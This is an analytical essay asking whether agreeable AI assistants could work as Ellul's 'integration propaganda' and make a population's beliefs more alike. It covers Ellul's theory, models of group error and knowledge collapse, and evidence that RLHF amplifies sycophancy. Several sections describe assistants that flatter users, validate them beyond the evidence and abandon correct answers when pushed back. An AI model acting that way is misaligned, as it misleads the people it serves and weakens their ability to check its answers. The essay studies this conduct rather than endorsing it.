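# Could agreeable AI assistants work as integration propaganda and make beliefs more alike?

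## What is integration propaganda, and how does it differ from agitation propaganda?

Integration propaganda is slow, continuous influence that leads people to adopt the beliefs and habits of their society and to keep them. The term comes from Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and historian of law, whose book *Propagandes* appeared in 1962 and in English, as *Propaganda*, in 1965. Ellul contrasted it with agitation propaganda, which stirs people to oppose something or to make an exceptional effort, usually openly and for a short time. Most people picture agitation when they hear the word "propaganda", with its posters, rallies and hated enemies. Ellul thought integration was more important in his time, and most of the book is about it.

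Many people now take everyday questions and opinions to AI assistants, chatbots that tend to agree with their users and can remember them between conversations. The influence Ellul described is often pleasant, and the people under it mostly want it, so an assistant that agrees with everybody might still work as propaganda. It is not yet clear whether this sort of agreement could leave a whole population thinking more alike.

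Ellul came to propaganda through a wider theory of modern society. He argued in a 1954 book that modern societies look for the most efficient method in everything, and in the 1950s he directed a centre for propaganda research at the University of Bordeaux (Chastenet, 2021, *Jacques Ellul et la propagande*). He saw propaganda as the same search for efficiency applied to people, so he set aside whether a cause was just and looked for effects common to Soviet, Nazi, Chinese and American propaganda.

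### Rousing people and settling them

Agitation propaganda usually comes from an opposition that wants to bring down a government or a social order, but governments use it too. Ellul cites Lenin, for example, who after taking power organised a long campaign of agitation to crush the kulaks, the better-off peasants who resisted the new regime. The agitator takes people out of their routine, names an enemy and asks for sacrifice. In Ellul's view, hatred is generally the agitator's most effective resource. A pamphlet or a rumour can be enough, because each convert passes the message on. The effect wears off quickly because people can't stay enthusiastic indefinitely, so experienced agitators break their goal into stages and let people rest in between.

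Integration propaganda targets a settled population. Ellul calls it "a propaganda of conformity" and says that it did not exist before the twentieth century, when societies began to need their members to share their assumptions and take part in daily life as well as vote occasionally. The United States is his most important example. It had to absorb immigrants with very different traditions, and its manufacturers needed millions of buyers who agreed on what the necessities of life were. A common "American way of life" met both needs. Films, advertisements and schools presented that life as normal and good, and people came to judge other things by it.

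| | Agitation propaganda | Integration propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Rebellion, war or an exceptional effort | Stable behaviour that fits the existing society |
| Duration | Short bursts, often in stages | Permanent |
| Visibility | Conspicuous | Hard to notice, even for some who spread it |
| Emotional tone | Hatred, enthusiasm, hope of quick change | Gentle, reasonable, reassuring |
| Typical audience | Poor, discontented, less informed | Comfortable, educated, well informed |
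| What success looks like | A strike, a revolt, a jump in output | People hold the common view and take it for their own |

Ellul offers little evidence for his claims about the audience for agitation, which rely on condescending generalisations about workers and African peoples. Historical examples give better support to the contrast in speed and aim. During the Second World War, the French heard in broadcasts from London and Algiers that the German occupiers were deliberately creating food shortages. This agitation made integration harder after the Liberation, because people expected plenty at once and the new government could neither control inflation nor maintain rationing. Ellul sees the same difficulty in every successful revolution, because the new rulers have taught people to rebel and must then persuade them to go back to work and wait.

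Integration propaganda is hard to notice, which makes it difficult to study and to resist. For example, Elwell (2026) writes in the chapter *Defining Propaganda* of *Technique and Control*, a book on Ellul's sociology, that many Americans can see propaganda at work in Russia or China but do not recognise its effects on their compatriots or themselves.

### Who makes it, who talks to whom, and whether it uses facts

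Ellul drew three more distinctions, and each of them removes something that people usually take to be essential to propaganda.

Sociological propaganda spreads through a way of life, often with no one intending it as propaganda, whereas political propaganda is the deliberate work of a government, party or pressure group that knows what it wants from the public. Ellul imagines an American film producer who has no wish to indoctrinate anyone but has absorbed the American way of life and puts it on the screen without realising it. Audiences pick up new standards of judgment from many such sources, and Ellul writes that the typical recipient adopts them "as if he had chosen them himself". Sociological propaganda can later become deliberate. The American film industry's code came to require films to promote "the proper standards of life", and the National Association of Manufacturers, a business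 lobby, raised its spending on messages in favour of American capitalism from half a million dollars in 1938 to five million in 1946. Ellul credits that campaign with preparing the way for the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 law that restricted trade unions, but he shows only that the law came after the campaign.

(There is a small dispute about the name. Dortseva (2024), in *Jacques Ellul's Concept of Propaganda*, maintains that Ellul wrote of "social" propaganda and that "sociological" is an error. She works from the Russian translation, however, and Chastenet, who cites the French edition, has *propagande sociologique*.)

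Sociological propaganda usually integrates and political propaganda usually agitates, but there are exceptions. In the chapter *Types and Functions of Propaganda*, Elwell cites a government vaccination campaign, which is political and deliberate but asks people only to fit in. He also notes that a party can use slow, diffuse methods to draw people into an oppositional view of the world, and he counts Fox News as an American case. This second exception matters for claims about conformity because people can integrate into a camp as well as a nation. The members of each camp then grow more alike, while the country as a whole may not.

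Ellul calls propaganda vertical when a leader addresses a crowd from above. The listeners respond to the leader and hardly communicate with one another, and the effect fades quickly unless someone renews it. Horizontal propaganda works through conversation among equals. Ellul found it in the political study groups of Mao's China and, in a milder form, in the "human relations" group methods of American organisations. A Chinese group had fifteen to twenty members of the same sex, age and class. Everyone had to speak, the tone was informal, and the person steering the discussion acted as a sort of host. Over many meetings, each member worked out a personal conviction that always matched the approved one. Ellul considered this far more binding than a speech, because people hold on to conclusions they believe they reached themselves.

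The method required that members not belong to other groups that might pull them a different way, which is why the Chinese Communists worked to break up the traditional family. It also required an enormous number of trained and loyal group leaders, since there were millions of groups. Elwell thinks the need for so many leaders helps explain why China later went back mostly to vertical methods.

Ellul accepted that propaganda works on feelings, but he denied that its content has to be emotional. He compared rational propaganda to a technical advertisement for a car engine. A reader who is not a mechanic forgets the specifications but keeps a glowing impression ("It's terrific!"). Similarly, an article full of figures on Soviet steel or American wheat makes a rational argument but leaves the reader with a vague admiration. Ellul added that the more facts people receive on a subject, the simpler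 the picture they keep, because they cannot hold all the facts together. He also believed that crude, impassioned propaganda was dying out, a forecast that now looks mistaken. Chastenet doubts it because of the conspiracy theories that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Elwell because of Donald Trump's political movement.

### Why educated people are exposed

Ellul thought that education protects people from agitation propaganda but makes them more susceptible to integration propaganda. Part of his reasoning is that newspapers don't reach people who cannot read or who spend all day finding food, and these people have no attention to spare for general questions. He cites German research from 1933 to 1938 which found that propaganda had no effect in remote districts where people could hardly read. Chastenet regrets that Ellul gives no source for this research.

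Konrad Kellen, one of the translators of Ellul's book, gives three reasons in his introduction why intellectuals are especially vulnerable to propaganda. They take in the most second-hand information that they cannot check. They feel obliged to have an opinion on every important question, so they need opinions faster than they can form them. They also trust their own judgment, which makes them careless. Ellul adds that intellectuals share their society's basic assumptions even when they oppose its government. French intellectuals who campaigned against the war in Algeria still believed in Technology, Nation and Progress, and he expected them to return to conformity once that dispute ended.

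Ellul claims that education increases exposure to propaganda, but in the same discussion he grants that high intelligence, broad culture and constant exercise of the critical faculties remain the best weapons against it. These claims are compatible only if most educated people have information but lack the habit of criticism. Ellul says something close to this, estimating that "perhaps 90 percent" of people can read but do not exercise their intelligence any further. Elwell considers the figure too high. Since it is a guess in any case, the claim that education increases exposure is best treated as a hypothesis.

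### How true statements can serve propaganda

Ellul had a stronger case when he denied that propaganda consists mainly of lies. Opponents can disprove a false statement of fact, so modern propagandists tend to state facts accurately and persuade by selecting and interpreting them. They can report that production rose by 30 percent without naming the starting year. They can also keep silent about a subject. About a fifth of the press directives that Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, issued between 1939 and 1944 were orders to do so.

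In one of Ellul's French examples, opponents of Pierre Mendès-France, prime minister in the 1950s, said that he had abandoned Indochina and Tunisia and liquidated the French banks in India. Ellul calls these "the plain facts", but the accusers left out the earlier policies that had led to these events, including an agreement on the Indian banks that the previous government had signed. A reader who checked each statement would have found it true and still come away with a distorted view.

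Accurate news also prepares people for propaganda. Ellul argues that when many people receive the same information, they come to care about the same questions and react to them in similar ways. This makes them somewhat more alike before anyone tries to persuade them.

### The willing recipient

Ellul argued that the person who receives propaganda, whom he called "the propagandee," is an accomplice who gets something from it. He thought most writing about propaganda was completely wrong to treat the audience as victims. This part of his theory comes closest to how an agreeable AI assistant behaves.

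One benefit of propaganda is relief from uncertainty. A person who follows the news sees thousands of events, most of them alarming, and cannot fit them together. Propaganda gives each event a place and a cause. Another benefit is company, since Ellul saw loneliness as the great ordeal of life in mass societies. The benefit he describes at most length is self-justification. People need to believe they are right and to have those around them believe it too, so they welcome anyone who gives them good reasons for what they already think and do.

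Ellul's best illustration is the newspaper reader. People buy a paper that reflects their own opinions and cancel the subscription if it strays. "He cannot stand anything that does not run on his rails," Ellul writes. Ellul argues that the paper still influences its readers, and he calls it simplistic to object that it only repeats their views. The reader began with a vague leaning and ends with a firm opinion, a stock of arguments and a readiness to act, which is a large change even though the direction is the same. Ellul calls this process crystallization. Elwell's *Effects on the Individual and Democracy* quotes his description of the result: "It eliminates inner conflicts, tensions, self-criticism, self-doubt."

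Two cautions apply when extending this to other settings. Ellul was describing the appeal of propaganda in general, and some of the satisfactions he lists, such as permission to hate, belong to agitation propaganda. Crystallization also does not necessarily make people's beliefs alike. Ellul expected the views of both left-wing and right-wing newspaper readers to harden. He thought rival propagandas do not cancel out, and compared the citizen to a boxer who takes a punch from the left, then one from the right, and only becomes groggier. He thought people in that position either give up on politics or commit to one side.

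### Does anything fall outside the concept?

The main scholarly objection is that Ellul defined propaganda so broadly that it covers almost everything. He saw this danger himself, and dismissed the claim that "everything is propaganda" as intellectual surrender. He also rejected a definition that covered any attempt to change opinions, because it would include every teacher and priest. Yet his own list of sociological propaganda includes advertising, commercial films, education, social work and the *Reader's Digest*. He admitted that people might find the grouping "arbitrary or artificial", but defended it by arguing that these influences use the same media and stereotypes as ordinary propaganda and promote a single way of life.

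Critics still find problems with Ellul's account. Chastenet reports the charge that Ellul fails to separate propaganda from mass communication as a whole. He also notes that sociological propaganda is close to what sociologists call political socialization, the ordinary process by which a society passes on its norms. The Canadian scholar Randal Marlin, whose 2005 essay Chastenet summarises, found contradictions between Ellul's definitions and his descriptions. Ellul's formal definition requires an organised group with methods and a purpose, and it is hard to see how the unwitting film producer meets it. Marlin also objected to the rule that propaganda must be total. Michael Moore's *Fahrenheit 9/11* looks like propaganda, yet it is a single film. Dortseva adds that Ellul makes a fetish of propaganda and so underestimates the influence of traditional institutions.

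Others object to Ellul's method. He piles up examples to support a theory he already holds, and he distrusted experiments and statistics, so it is hard to say what would have counted against him. Chastenet offers two French elections as a check on Ellul's pessimism. Édouard Balladur lost in 1995 despite massive support from broadcasters, and Nicolas Sarkozy lost in 2012 after years of unmatched media presence. These cases are evidence against an exaggerated view of political campaigns, but they provide little evidence about slow changes in what all the candidates and voters take for granted.

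The objection about breadth is strong. If every lasting influence on belief counts as integration propaganda, then an AI assistant counts too, and we learn nothing by calling it that. But Ellul's text contains one limit that researchers can test. He says that in a country that lives by sociological propaganda, the various influences "converge toward the same point", and he gives France in 1960 as a society where they did not.

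### Assistants, and three ways opinions can change

A language model is a program that calculates what text is likely to follow the text it has so far. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to give useful replies. An assistant is a chatbot built on such a model for everyday questions, advice and tasks.

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the evidence warrants. An assistant is sycophantic if it calls a hopeless business plan sound because the author seems proud of it, but not if it praises a plan that is sound. Personalization means adapting replies to what the assistant has stored or inferred about a user. An assistant can do either without the other. It can flatter a user it knows nothing about, or remember that a user is a nurse and adjust its medical answers without agreeing with any of the user's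 opinions.

Homogenization, polarization and entrenchment are easy to confuse. Homogenization means that beliefs across a population become less spread out, whatever the average belief is. Polarization means that groups with opposed views move further apart. Entrenchment means that an individual becomes more certain of a view they already hold, or more extreme in it.

Suppose five people rate a proposed tax from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), and their answers are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. In this example it is 2.8. The table also gives the gap between the average of the two lowest answers (the opponents) and the average of the two highest (the supporters).

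| What happens | The five opinions | Standard deviation | Gap between the sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Homogenization | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Polarization | 0, 1, 5, 9, 10 | 4.0 | 9 |
| Entrenchment in certainty only | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, each held more firmly | 2.8 | 6 |
| Conformity within each camp | 2, 2, 5, 8, 8 | 2.7 | 6 |

The average is 5 in every row, so a poll that reported only the average would miss all of these changes. Homogenization could also have left opinions at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, with the same spread of 1.4 but an average of 8. Entrenchment can leave opinions unchanged, in which case it can be detected only by asking people how sure they are. If entrenchment makes people on both sides more extreme, the result is polarization. The last row shows the situation that Elwell's partisan example suggests, in which disagreement inside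 each camp has vanished but the overall spread has barely changed.

An assistant that simply told each of the five people that they were right would not produce the second row. They might stay where they started and become surer of themselves, or move further apart. The people at 1 and 9 would move toward each other only if the assistant, while agreeing with them, also gave both the same thing, such as a framing of the question or a set of facts, or affected both in a way that weakened their differences.

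## What would make an agreeable assistant a case of integration propaganda?

An agreeable assistant would be a case of integration propaganda if it met five conditions. People would have to use it continuously, and it would have to give them some content in common. Their beliefs would have to move toward that content, mostly without their noticing, and the result would have to stabilise the society they already live in. These conditions follow Ellul's description, but he mostly assumed that people surrounded by a common message will move toward it, and that step needs separate evidence for assistants.

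| Condition | What would have to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous exposure | People bring everyday questions to assistants for years, on many subjects | They use assistants rarely, or only for tasks such as fixing code |
| Common content | Users with different opinions get the same position, framing or selection of facts | Answers differ as much as the users do |
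| Movement toward the content | Users who start far from it shift more than users who start near it | Users stay put, move apart or all shift by the same amount |
| Low awareness | Users take the resulting opinions for their own | Users notice the influence and discount it |
| Stabilisation | The common content favours existing institutions and habits | The common content unsettles them |

Exposure, common content and movement are matters of fact that researchers can check by studying how people use assistants, asking the same question from many accounts, and measuring opinions before and after. To meet the condition on movement, opinions have to move closer together. If an assistant moved each of the five people who rated a tax at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 up by one point, the average would rise to 6, but the standard deviation would still be 2.8 and they would disagree as much as before.

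Researchers can also measure whether people are aware of an assistant's influence, but whether integration propaganda requires them to be unaware is a question of definition. Ellul thought integration propaganda was hard to notice. Yet people who know that an assistant leans a certain way, and follow it anyway because it is convenient, still end up with more similar beliefs. It therefore seems better to treat low awareness as typical of integration propaganda than as essential to it.

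Of the five conditions, stabilisation depends most on definition, because somebody has to say what the existing order is. Suppose an assistant gently led a nation of meat-eaters to give up meat. People might disagree much less about food, and the other four conditions could all hold, but most people would call this reform rather than stabilisation. In a country with two hostile parties, it is even less clear which order an assistant would have to stabilise.

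### Does propaganda need a propagandist?

Many definitions of propaganda exclude an assistant that nobody designed to change opinions. In *Propaganda and Persuasion*, Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell define propaganda as a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" for the propagandist's own ends. Much recent writing on generative AI also concentrates on deliberate use. The article *Slopaganda* deals with strategies that affect a group's decisions "intentionally, by design". *An Ellulian analysis of propaganda in the context of generative AI* (Bi, Su and Liu, 2024) applies Ellul's theory to the technology.

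Ellul's formal definition of propaganda, which involves an organised group, doesn't support the comparison either. Hinlicky quotes it in *Revisiting Ellul on Propaganda*, and it describes the people under propaganda as "psychologically unified through psychological manipulations and incorporated in an organization". Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister has not joined an organisation. The case for treating assistants as integration propaganda therefore has to rest on Ellul's account of sociological propaganda, in which a film producer can spread a way of life without meaning to.

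Developers act more deliberately than that producer. They train assistants on people's ratings of their answers, and some publish documents that set out the values an assistant should follow. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of research on chatbots, object that a small group inside one organisation writes such a document and then applies it to every user, whatever the user's culture. Still, choosing an assistant's character is different from choosing what the public will believe. A company that rewards friendly answers may only want satisfied customers. (A company or government could also steer an assistant on purpose, which would remove the objection about intent altogether.)

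Part of this dispute is about words. A reader who thinks propaganda requires intent can call the effect "unintended integration" without changing any measurement. But intent affects what we should expect. A propagandist whose campaign fails will try something else, whereas nobody corrects an unintended influence when it changes direction, so there is less reason to expect it to push the same way on many subjects or to survive the next round of training. Anyone who drops the requirement of intent should therefore ask for better evidence of common content.

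A separate doubt is that assistants work through conversation, and Ellul also wrote that propaganda ends where simple dialogue begins. His account of the Chinese study groups, in which everyone talked and reached the approved conclusion, suggests that by dialogue he meant an exchange whose outcome nobody has settled beforehand. In *ChatGPT, a colonialist agent of lifeworlds*, Martineau, Berlinski and Rowe (2026) deny that talking to ChatGPT is the kind of dialogue democracy needs. They draw on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that citizens build a common world through conversations that are not just a means to something else. They argue that exchanges with ChatGPT can only be a means, because the program produces probable sentences without understanding them.

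Their premise about understanding is disputed, but a weaker argument supports most of their conclusion without it. If an assistant gives in whenever the user pushes back, the conversation can't test the user's opinion, however much the assistant understands. An assistant that kept to the evidence under pressure would offer something closer to dialogue.

### What could a mirror have in common with other mirrors?

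United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the agreeable chatbot as "a mirror that reflects your beliefs back at you, slightly amplified". If that is accurate, a socialist and a libertarian hear opposite things, and the chatbot gives them no common view to adopt. *AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok for this, using language models to play users with different politics and testing whether the assistants would present them with different political realities.

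If assistants only repeated each user's views back to them on every subject, the comparison with integration propaganda would fail. Anyone defending the comparison has to identify something that assistants convey to all users even while agreeing with each of them, and there are three plausible candidates.

One condition is a shared default, the view an assistant's answers lean toward when it knows nothing about the user. People have no firm opinion on most of the things they ask about. Someone who asks why a war started, or whether rent control works, may give the assistant nothing to agree with, so the answer follows the default. The assistant's friendly manner makes that answer easier to accept. An assistant can also agree with a user and then give the default answer in the same conversation. It might tell a landlord and a tenant, separately, that their frustration is reasonable, then give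 each the same four considerations about rent control in the same order.

An assistant can't agree with someone who rates the tax at 1 while also telling them the answer is 5. On this account, then, the assistant's default answer should have the most influence where opinions are weak or missing, and the least where people already feel strongly. If experiments found the largest shifts among committed partisans, sycophancy would be a poor explanation for them.

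Ghosh and colleagues make a broader argument under the heading "Manufactured Consensus". They write that chatbots have political leanings, which show up in small choices about which facts to present and which assumptions to build in. Chatbots also validate their users, who trust them more as a result. Ghosh and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that people see chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading than human sources, and so are less resistant to views they don't hold. In their account, the chatbot's single authoritative voice lets these influences reach the user. They would replace it with several personas side by side, such as a sceptic, an optimist and a fact checker.

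The argument gives a plausible account of how one person's opinion might shift, but most of its evidence is about individuals, not whole populations. Even if a million people each hear a single voice, those voices might differ, so people's beliefs wouldn't necessarily become more alike. The review also predicts both more polarization and more uniform beliefs. It links ideological bias in chatbots to echo chambers and polarization, and the narrow range of their answers to uniformity. Both could happen, for instance on different subjects, but the review doesn't explain where to expect each. Hearing several voices isn't a sure remedy either. In one experiment the review cites, a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, and Ghosh and colleagues accept that a group of like-minded personas could increase the pressure to conform.

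Approval of whatever is conventional is another candidate, and probably the closest to what Ellul had in mind. Most of the plans people describe to an assistant are ordinary ones, such as finishing a degree, asking for a raise or buying a house. An assistant that approved of every plan would therefore mostly be approving of the usual way of life, even though it had no message of its own. But it would equally encourage the few who wanted to leave their jobs and live in a commune. Both groups would feel surer of themselves, which might stabilise a society without making its members any more alike.

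An agreeable assistant would make beliefs more alike only if it encouraged ordinary plans more than unusual ones of equal merit. Researchers could check this by submitting pairs of plans that carry the same risk and differ only in how common they are. There is some reason to expect assistants to favor one culture's idea of normal. Ghosh and colleagues describe a test that compared four language models' answers with survey answers from Egypt and the United States. The models' answers stayed closer to Western views even when the researchers asked in the local language.

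The remaining candidate is a shared style of reasoning. Two users might keep their opposite conclusions but learn to divide up problems in the same way, weigh the same kinds of evidence and overlook the same alternatives. Sourati (2026) argues that language models reproduce the dominant patterns in their training text, which makes style and concepts more uniform and leaves less room for other voices. The models themselves can understate disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues report that when language models simulated the positions of 277 professional philosophers, the simulated philosophers agreed on matters that divide the real ones.

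A shared style of reasoning, however, is the weakest of the three routes to common beliefs. Philosophers and judges on the same court train in much the same methods of argument, yet they disagree throughout their careers. A common style could still affect which ideas a society fails to think of. Showing that it makes beliefs converge would require separate evidence that people who reason alike reach the same conclusions.

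### When is convergence just learning?

Assistants that bring people's beliefs closer together can do good if those beliefs are right. A population in which everyone accepts that bacteria cause cholera has less disagreement than one in which half blame bad air, and it is better off. Schools, encyclopedias and doctors reduce this kind of disagreement on purpose. Where the evidence is good, convergence has an innocent explanation, since people who respond to the same facts should reach the same conclusions.

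The objection gets stronger as assistants get more accurate. For many people, the realistic alternative to an assistant is a rumour, a search result or a confident relative. If the assistant is right more often and gives reasons, the user gets a kind of help that only well-connected people used to have. Calling this propaganda would make the term too broad to distinguish actual propaganda.

Ellul thought propaganda worked best with accurate facts, so for him true content would not rule it out. He was concerned with what people can do with a fact. *Information and Propaganda* argues that serious information presupposes knowledge of history, geography, politics and economics, a trained memory, and an ability to put things together. Without these, he writes, "the information means nothing at all". He had seen French intellectuals contradict their earlier statements about the people's republics,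 apparently without remembering them. A reader who picks up a correct conclusion without the knowledge behind it holds it much like a slogan. According to the chapter *Effects on the Individual and Democracy*, propaganda also leaves opinions "hardened and resistant to new facts". Someone who has learned something, by contrast, will usually change their mind when shown better evidence.

Taken literally, Ellul's standard is too high. Hardly anyone can reconstruct the case for the age of the universe or the safety of an anaesthetic, and it is sensible to trust a reliable source about such things. A more workable test is whether the assistant's answer would change if the evidence changed, and whether the user's opinion would then change too. A user can pass this test without being an expert. Sycophancy fails it by definition, because a sycophantic answer depends on the user's opinion instead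 of the evidence.

Convergence on the cause of cholera easily passes the test. The learning objection is much weaker on questions such as how to weigh liberty against equality, where evidence alone can't settle the answer. Many questions fall between these. An answer about the effects of immigration on wages, for example, mixes findings with judgements about what matters, and an assistant can present both in the same even tone. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) calls it a central challenge to separate beneficial from harmful influence on beliefs in a way that people can accept as legitimate. Until researchers can do that, a fall in disagreement is not by itself evidence of propaganda.

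### How a group can lose when each member gains

Convergence can make a group's decisions worse even when every member ends up better informed. Suppose 101 judges vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, because more than half of them are unlikely to be wrong at once. (This is an instance of the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.) If they all follow an assistant that is right 80 percent of the time, each judge's accuracy rises from 60 to 80 percent, but the majority's falls from 98 to 80 percent, because every judge is wrong whenever the assistant is.

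The loss begins well before everyone follows the assistant. In the table below, some judges follow it and the rest judge independently, each with 60 percent accuracy.

| Judges who follow the assistant | Average accuracy of a judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 11 | 62% | 95% |
| 21 | 64% | 86% |
| 31 | 66% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

Thirty-one followers are enough to cause nearly all the damage. When the assistant is wrong, all 31 vote wrongly, so a correct majority needs 51 correct votes from the other 70 judges, who cast 42 on average.

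All of this depends on independence, which means that one judge's mistake on a question doesn't change the chance that another judge will make it too. Real people's mistakes often aren't independent, because they went to similar schools, read the same newspapers and fall for the same misleading evidence. Suppose that two thirds of questions are fairly straightforward, and each judge has a 75 percent chance of getting them right, while one third are misleading, and each judge has only a 30 percent chance. A judge's overall accuracy is still 60 percent. But the majority now gets nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 67 percent of the time. An assistant that is right 80 percent of the time would help this group a good deal.

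The harm from a common source therefore depends on how varied people's errors were before they started using it, and on how accurate the assistant is. If the judges had been independent, an assistant that was right 99 percent of the time would make both the majority and each judge more accurate. An assistant that only echoed each judge's first opinion would leave the votes unchanged, so the majority would still be right 98 percent of the time. But it might do harm by making the judges too sure of themselves to listen to one another.

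*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) supports the idea that the problem is everyone using the same source. In its mathematical model, people learn from one another and from an AI that trains on their beliefs and gives them back a summary. Separate AI systems, each trained on nearby people or on one topic, improve learning in every environment the model covers. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one dimension of what people are trying to learn.

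### Knowledge collapse

A group can also lose because its members stop producing something that others need. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) build an economic model of this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They assume that each person needs both general and specific knowledge to make a good decision, and that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge about how stocks and bonds work, and specific knowledge about their own plans and tolerance for risk.

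People gain both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. Studying your own investments teaches you about yourself and adds a little to what the community knows about investing. You get almost none of the benefit of that addition, so you ignore it when deciding how hard to study. When an AI gives good personal advice, people sensibly study less. Their own decisions improve for the time being, but they stop replenishing the community's general knowledge.

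The stock needs topping up because the world changes. If X is the precision of general knowledge (a higher number means less uncertainty), the next generation inherits

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + contributions) + change in the world.

In a made-up example, X starts at 4, each generation contributes 4, and change in the world adds 1/8 to the uncertainty. The contribution raises X to 8, which means an uncertainty of 1/8. Change in the world brings that to 1/4, so X returns to 4. If AI advice halves the contributions, X drops to about 3.4 in the next generation, and would settle near 3.1 if contributions stayed at 2. But contributions fall further, because people gain less by studying their own situation when there is less general knowledge.

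Whether the decline stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The threshold in the model is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4 percent. Below that threshold, general knowledge settles at a lower but positive level. Above it, general knowledge falls to zero in any community that starts with too little of it, and in every community if the AI's advice is accurate enough. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "knowledge collapse". Under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare first rises and then falls as the AI becomes more accurate. Pooling human knowledge more effectively always helps, but the AI accuracy that a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool what they know.

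This argument supports the comparison with propaganda less than its name might suggest. The AI in the model gives personal advice and doesn't flatter anyone or push a common view. People in the same community draw on the same general knowledge before and after the AI arrives, but that knowledge becomes less accurate. The model shows that a tool can help each user and still harm them all in the long run, but disagreement doesn't fall in the model.

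Its bleakest result also rests on strong assumptions. In the basic version, the AI gives personal advice but no general knowledge, although people often ask real assistants general questions. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in extensions and find similar dynamics when AI also pools human knowledge better. The dynamics are also similar when AI generates new data that can't fully replace human effort, but some general knowledge then survives the collapse. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and that its people all have the same preferences. The model leaves out a grandmother who goes on teaching what she knows, and Robbins argues that including her would change the results about stability.

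The evidence from outside the model is narrower. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and on Wikipedia pages about subjects that ChatGPT handles well. These studies suggest that people contribute less to shared knowledge when an assistant can answer them privately. They don't establish that programmers know less, or that effort in any real field falls steeply enough to reach the model's threshold. The remedy in the MIT Stone Center summary of the paper therefore looks premature. It is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, the kind that gives such personal recommendations, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

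## Why do assistants agree with their users, and how strongly?

Assistants agree with their users partly because developers train them using people's judgments of their replies, and people tend to like replies that take their side. In tests from 2025, assistants approved of what users had done far more often than human advisers did, although the rate varied widely between models.

### From a rater's choice to an assistant's habit

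Developers first train a language model on examples of good replies, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this second stage, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any reply a score. Developers then adjust the assistant so that it produces high-scoring replies more often.

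Suppose a tenant writes that the law lets him stop paying rent because his landlord hasn't fixed the heating, and asks for help with a letter saying so. Reply A tells him he is right to stand up for himself and drafts a firm letter. Reply B warns that in many places tenants who stop paying can be evicted even when the landlord is at fault, asks where he lives, and offers a letter demanding the repair. B is better advice, but the raters have only a few minutes and don't know tenancy law, and A is friendlier and does exactly what the tenant asked. Suppose 55 out of 100 raters choose A.

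The bias enters here because the data record which reply won but not why. If replies that approve of the user win slightly more often across thousands of pairs, the reward model will score approval slightly higher, even on questions where raters would have known not to reward it.

Optimisation can then turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Reward models commonly treat the odds that one reply beats another as e raised to the difference between their scores, so odds of 55 to 45 mean that A scores 0.2 higher. Developers usually train the assistant to raise its score, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In the ideal case,

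new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(score difference / penalty strength).

If the assistant was at first equally likely to give either reply and the penalty strength is 0.1, the odds in favor of the agreeable reply, A, become e², or about 7 to 1. The assistant then gives that reply 88 percent of the time, although only 55 percent of raters preferred it. Halving the penalty strength raises the figure to 98 percent. Other signals can have the opposite effect. With the penalty strength at 0.1, an accuracy check that added 0.3 to B's score would reduce the share of A replies to 27 percent.

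*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy rises when sycophantic replies make up a larger share of the model's high-scoring replies than of all its replies. The paper also derives a remedy that stays as close as possible to the standard result while preventing this stage of training from increasing sycophancy, though it would not remove any the model already had.

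Evidence that real raters have this bias goes back to 2023, when Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied comparisons the company had collected for training. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising for these preferences sometimes made replies less truthful. They also found that models often abandoned correct answers when a user objected as mildly as "Are you sure?"

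That early work mostly measured agreement with checkable claims. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to approval of the users themselves, where there is often no correct answer. It examined datasets that developers use for training, which pair preferred replies with rejected ones. In three datasets containing requests for advice, 38 percent of the preferred replies validated the user's feelings or point of view, compared with 33 percent of the rejected ones. The difference is small, but optimisation could magnify it.

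The researchers also retrained Llama-8B, a small model from Meta, on pairs in which the preferred reply was validating only if human advisers had been validating too. The model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did before the retraining, and 12 points less often than people did afterwards. This is better evidence that preferences cause the validation than the comparison of datasets is, because the researchers changed the preferences and the model's behaviour then changed.

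Preferences don't explain all of this agreement. Assistants also tend to accept the way a user frames a problem. The models that Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested did so in 88 percent of replies to requests for advice, compared with 60 percent for people. Yet the preferred replies in the training data accepted the user's framing no more often than the rejected ones, and retraining hardly reduced the tendency. Perhaps training a program to carry out requests also leads it to accept how they are framed.

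### The GPT-4o update

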